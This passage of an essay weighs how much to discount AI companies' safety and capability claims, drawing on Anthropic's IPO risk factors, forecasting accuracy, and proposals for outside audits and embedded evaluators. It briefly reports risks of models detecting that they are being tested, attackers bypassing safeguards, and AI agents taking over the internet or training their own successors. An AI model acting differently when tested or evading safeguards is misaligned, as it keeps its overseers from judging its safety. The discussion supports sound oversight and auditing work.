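On safety, Anthropic wrote that it has strict guardrails and trusted access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In the prospectus's risk factors, which list what could go wrong, it wrote that it cannot guarantee the safeguards will be adequate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that, according to the company, attackers might bypass the safeguards, the safeguards might become outdated, or someone might disable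 them by accident.

Anthropic also disclosed limits to its safety tests in its risk factors. In a draft that Wang and Soni saw in September, the company called models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some abilities may be discovered only after release, when it might have to withdraw or retrain the model. Anthropic had acknowledged similar problems in its technical documents, but the prospectus was addressed to people who could sue if the company omitted them.

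One of the warnings is also a capability claim. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic wrote that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". A reader who discounts the warning as hype about self-improving AI also rejects the company's reason for thinking its safeguards might fall behind.

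#### How much the warnings are worth

The law gives companies a strong reason to disclose every serious risk but little reason to avoid exaggerating one. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors make up 28% of its filing, compared with 38 pages, or about 14%, for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The difference suggests that Anthropic has more risks to disclose or is more willing to disclose them, but page counts don't measure how likely the harms are.

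A company would probably warn of catastrophe whether it thought the chance was one in 10,000 or one in ten. Anthropic's warning is therefore good evidence that it cannot rule out such a failure, but very weak evidence of how likely one is. A definite promise would be more informative, because a false one could lead to a lawsuit.

Anthropic's staff have also been more alarming in public than the company was in the prospectus. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Boston 25 News, Amodei said in September that AI might be six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi says the company mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing and treats most alignment problems as ordinary. He thinks Anthropic is "downplaying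 the danger quite a lot", as well as its willingness to bear real costs for safety, in order to look as much like a normal company as it can.

The gap between these accounts doesn't settle which is right. Securities law is about investors' losses, and in September the small news site The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe the possibility of catastrophe in terms of regulatory trouble, reputational damage and legal liability, which it largely did. For example, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and listed safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm as the possible results. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus that covers them. The present rules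 allow a company to omit harms to the public that would never affect its share price.

The warnings do not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. Admitting to catastrophic risk therefore did the company less harm than one might expect, which weakens the argument that a company would do so only if it were sincere. The strong demand doesn't show that the warnings attracted buyers, who also had rapid revenue growth to consider.

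Insurers may offer a better test, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. According to International Business Times, The Wall Street Journal found that Anthropic had told investors the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. If insurers do refuse to cover such an incident, they may think it is likely, or they may only be unable to estimate the odds or afford the loss.

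### When the discount on ability is too large

A sceptic can also discount capability claims too heavily. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to predict progress on several AI benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared the institute's forecasts with the results. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the specialists 8.6%.

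The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on a newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. Most of these forecasters had no product to sell. Sceptics who replace a company's forecast with their own may therefore be replacing an exaggeration with an underestimate.

However, a model's benchmark scores may not predict its practical effects. In the laboratory trial on biological misuse, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the work, with or without AI. Experts can thus underestimate future benchmark scores while overestimating what those scores will mean in practice. A repeatable benchmark score usually deserves only a small discount for the company's interest. A claim about what people will achieve with the model in a laboratory, an office or a hospital deserves a larger discount until someone has measured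 it there.

A sceptic who discounts capability claims too heavily can also underestimate the risk, even after judging the safeguards correctly, because the risk can never exceed the chance that the system is capable of causing the harm. A sceptic who feels safe mainly because the system seems weak should check that it is weak as carefully as they would check a company's safety assurance.

### Audits instead of discounts

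Readers discount a claim partly because of who made it, but an auditor with enough access could test the claim itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential material such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. An inspection limited to products on sale would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

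The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now a good audit can reduce the need for a discount but can't remove it.

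Giving auditors access would still help with material that companies keep from the public. Anthropic, for example, redacted a whole appendix of its first risk report under version 3.0 of its scaling policy. There may be good security reasons for that, but an ordinary reader, unlike an auditor with access, can't tell whether the missing pages support the company's conclusions.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. The proposal therefore recommends continuous automated monitoring, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may favour lenient ones. The proposed remedies include standard terms of engagement, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body modelled on the one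 for auditors of American public companies. The proposal warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" without high standards.

The proposal's contributors include people from Apollo Research and METR, which assess AI developers and would be obvious candidates to do the additional auditing it recommends, so they have interests of their own. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but a sceptic should hold it to the same standard as developers' claims.

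Embedding outside evaluators inside a company is a faster step, and both leading developers have promised to do it. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will embed evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Evaluators who work alongside the staff can notice things that a finished report would leave out. But they depend on the company for access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did too, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage future invitations. Apollo also faces limits on publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it.

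Access also doesn't give evaluators the power to halt a test. In June, OpenAI's staff traced a warning to the right test and let the test continue. An outside evaluator working alongside them might only have been able to object. Embedded evaluators would be more useful if the company agreed in advance which findings would halt a test or a release, and let the evaluators publish any decision to continue despite such a finding.

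Illinois will begin requiring audits in 2028, so companies will no longer be able to choose whether to let auditors in. But if auditors check a company only against its own safety policy, the company can pass by weakening the policy first, and Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Companies could also have AI systems that can design and train their own successors before the first required audit is complete, if OpenAI is right to expect such systems by March 2028.
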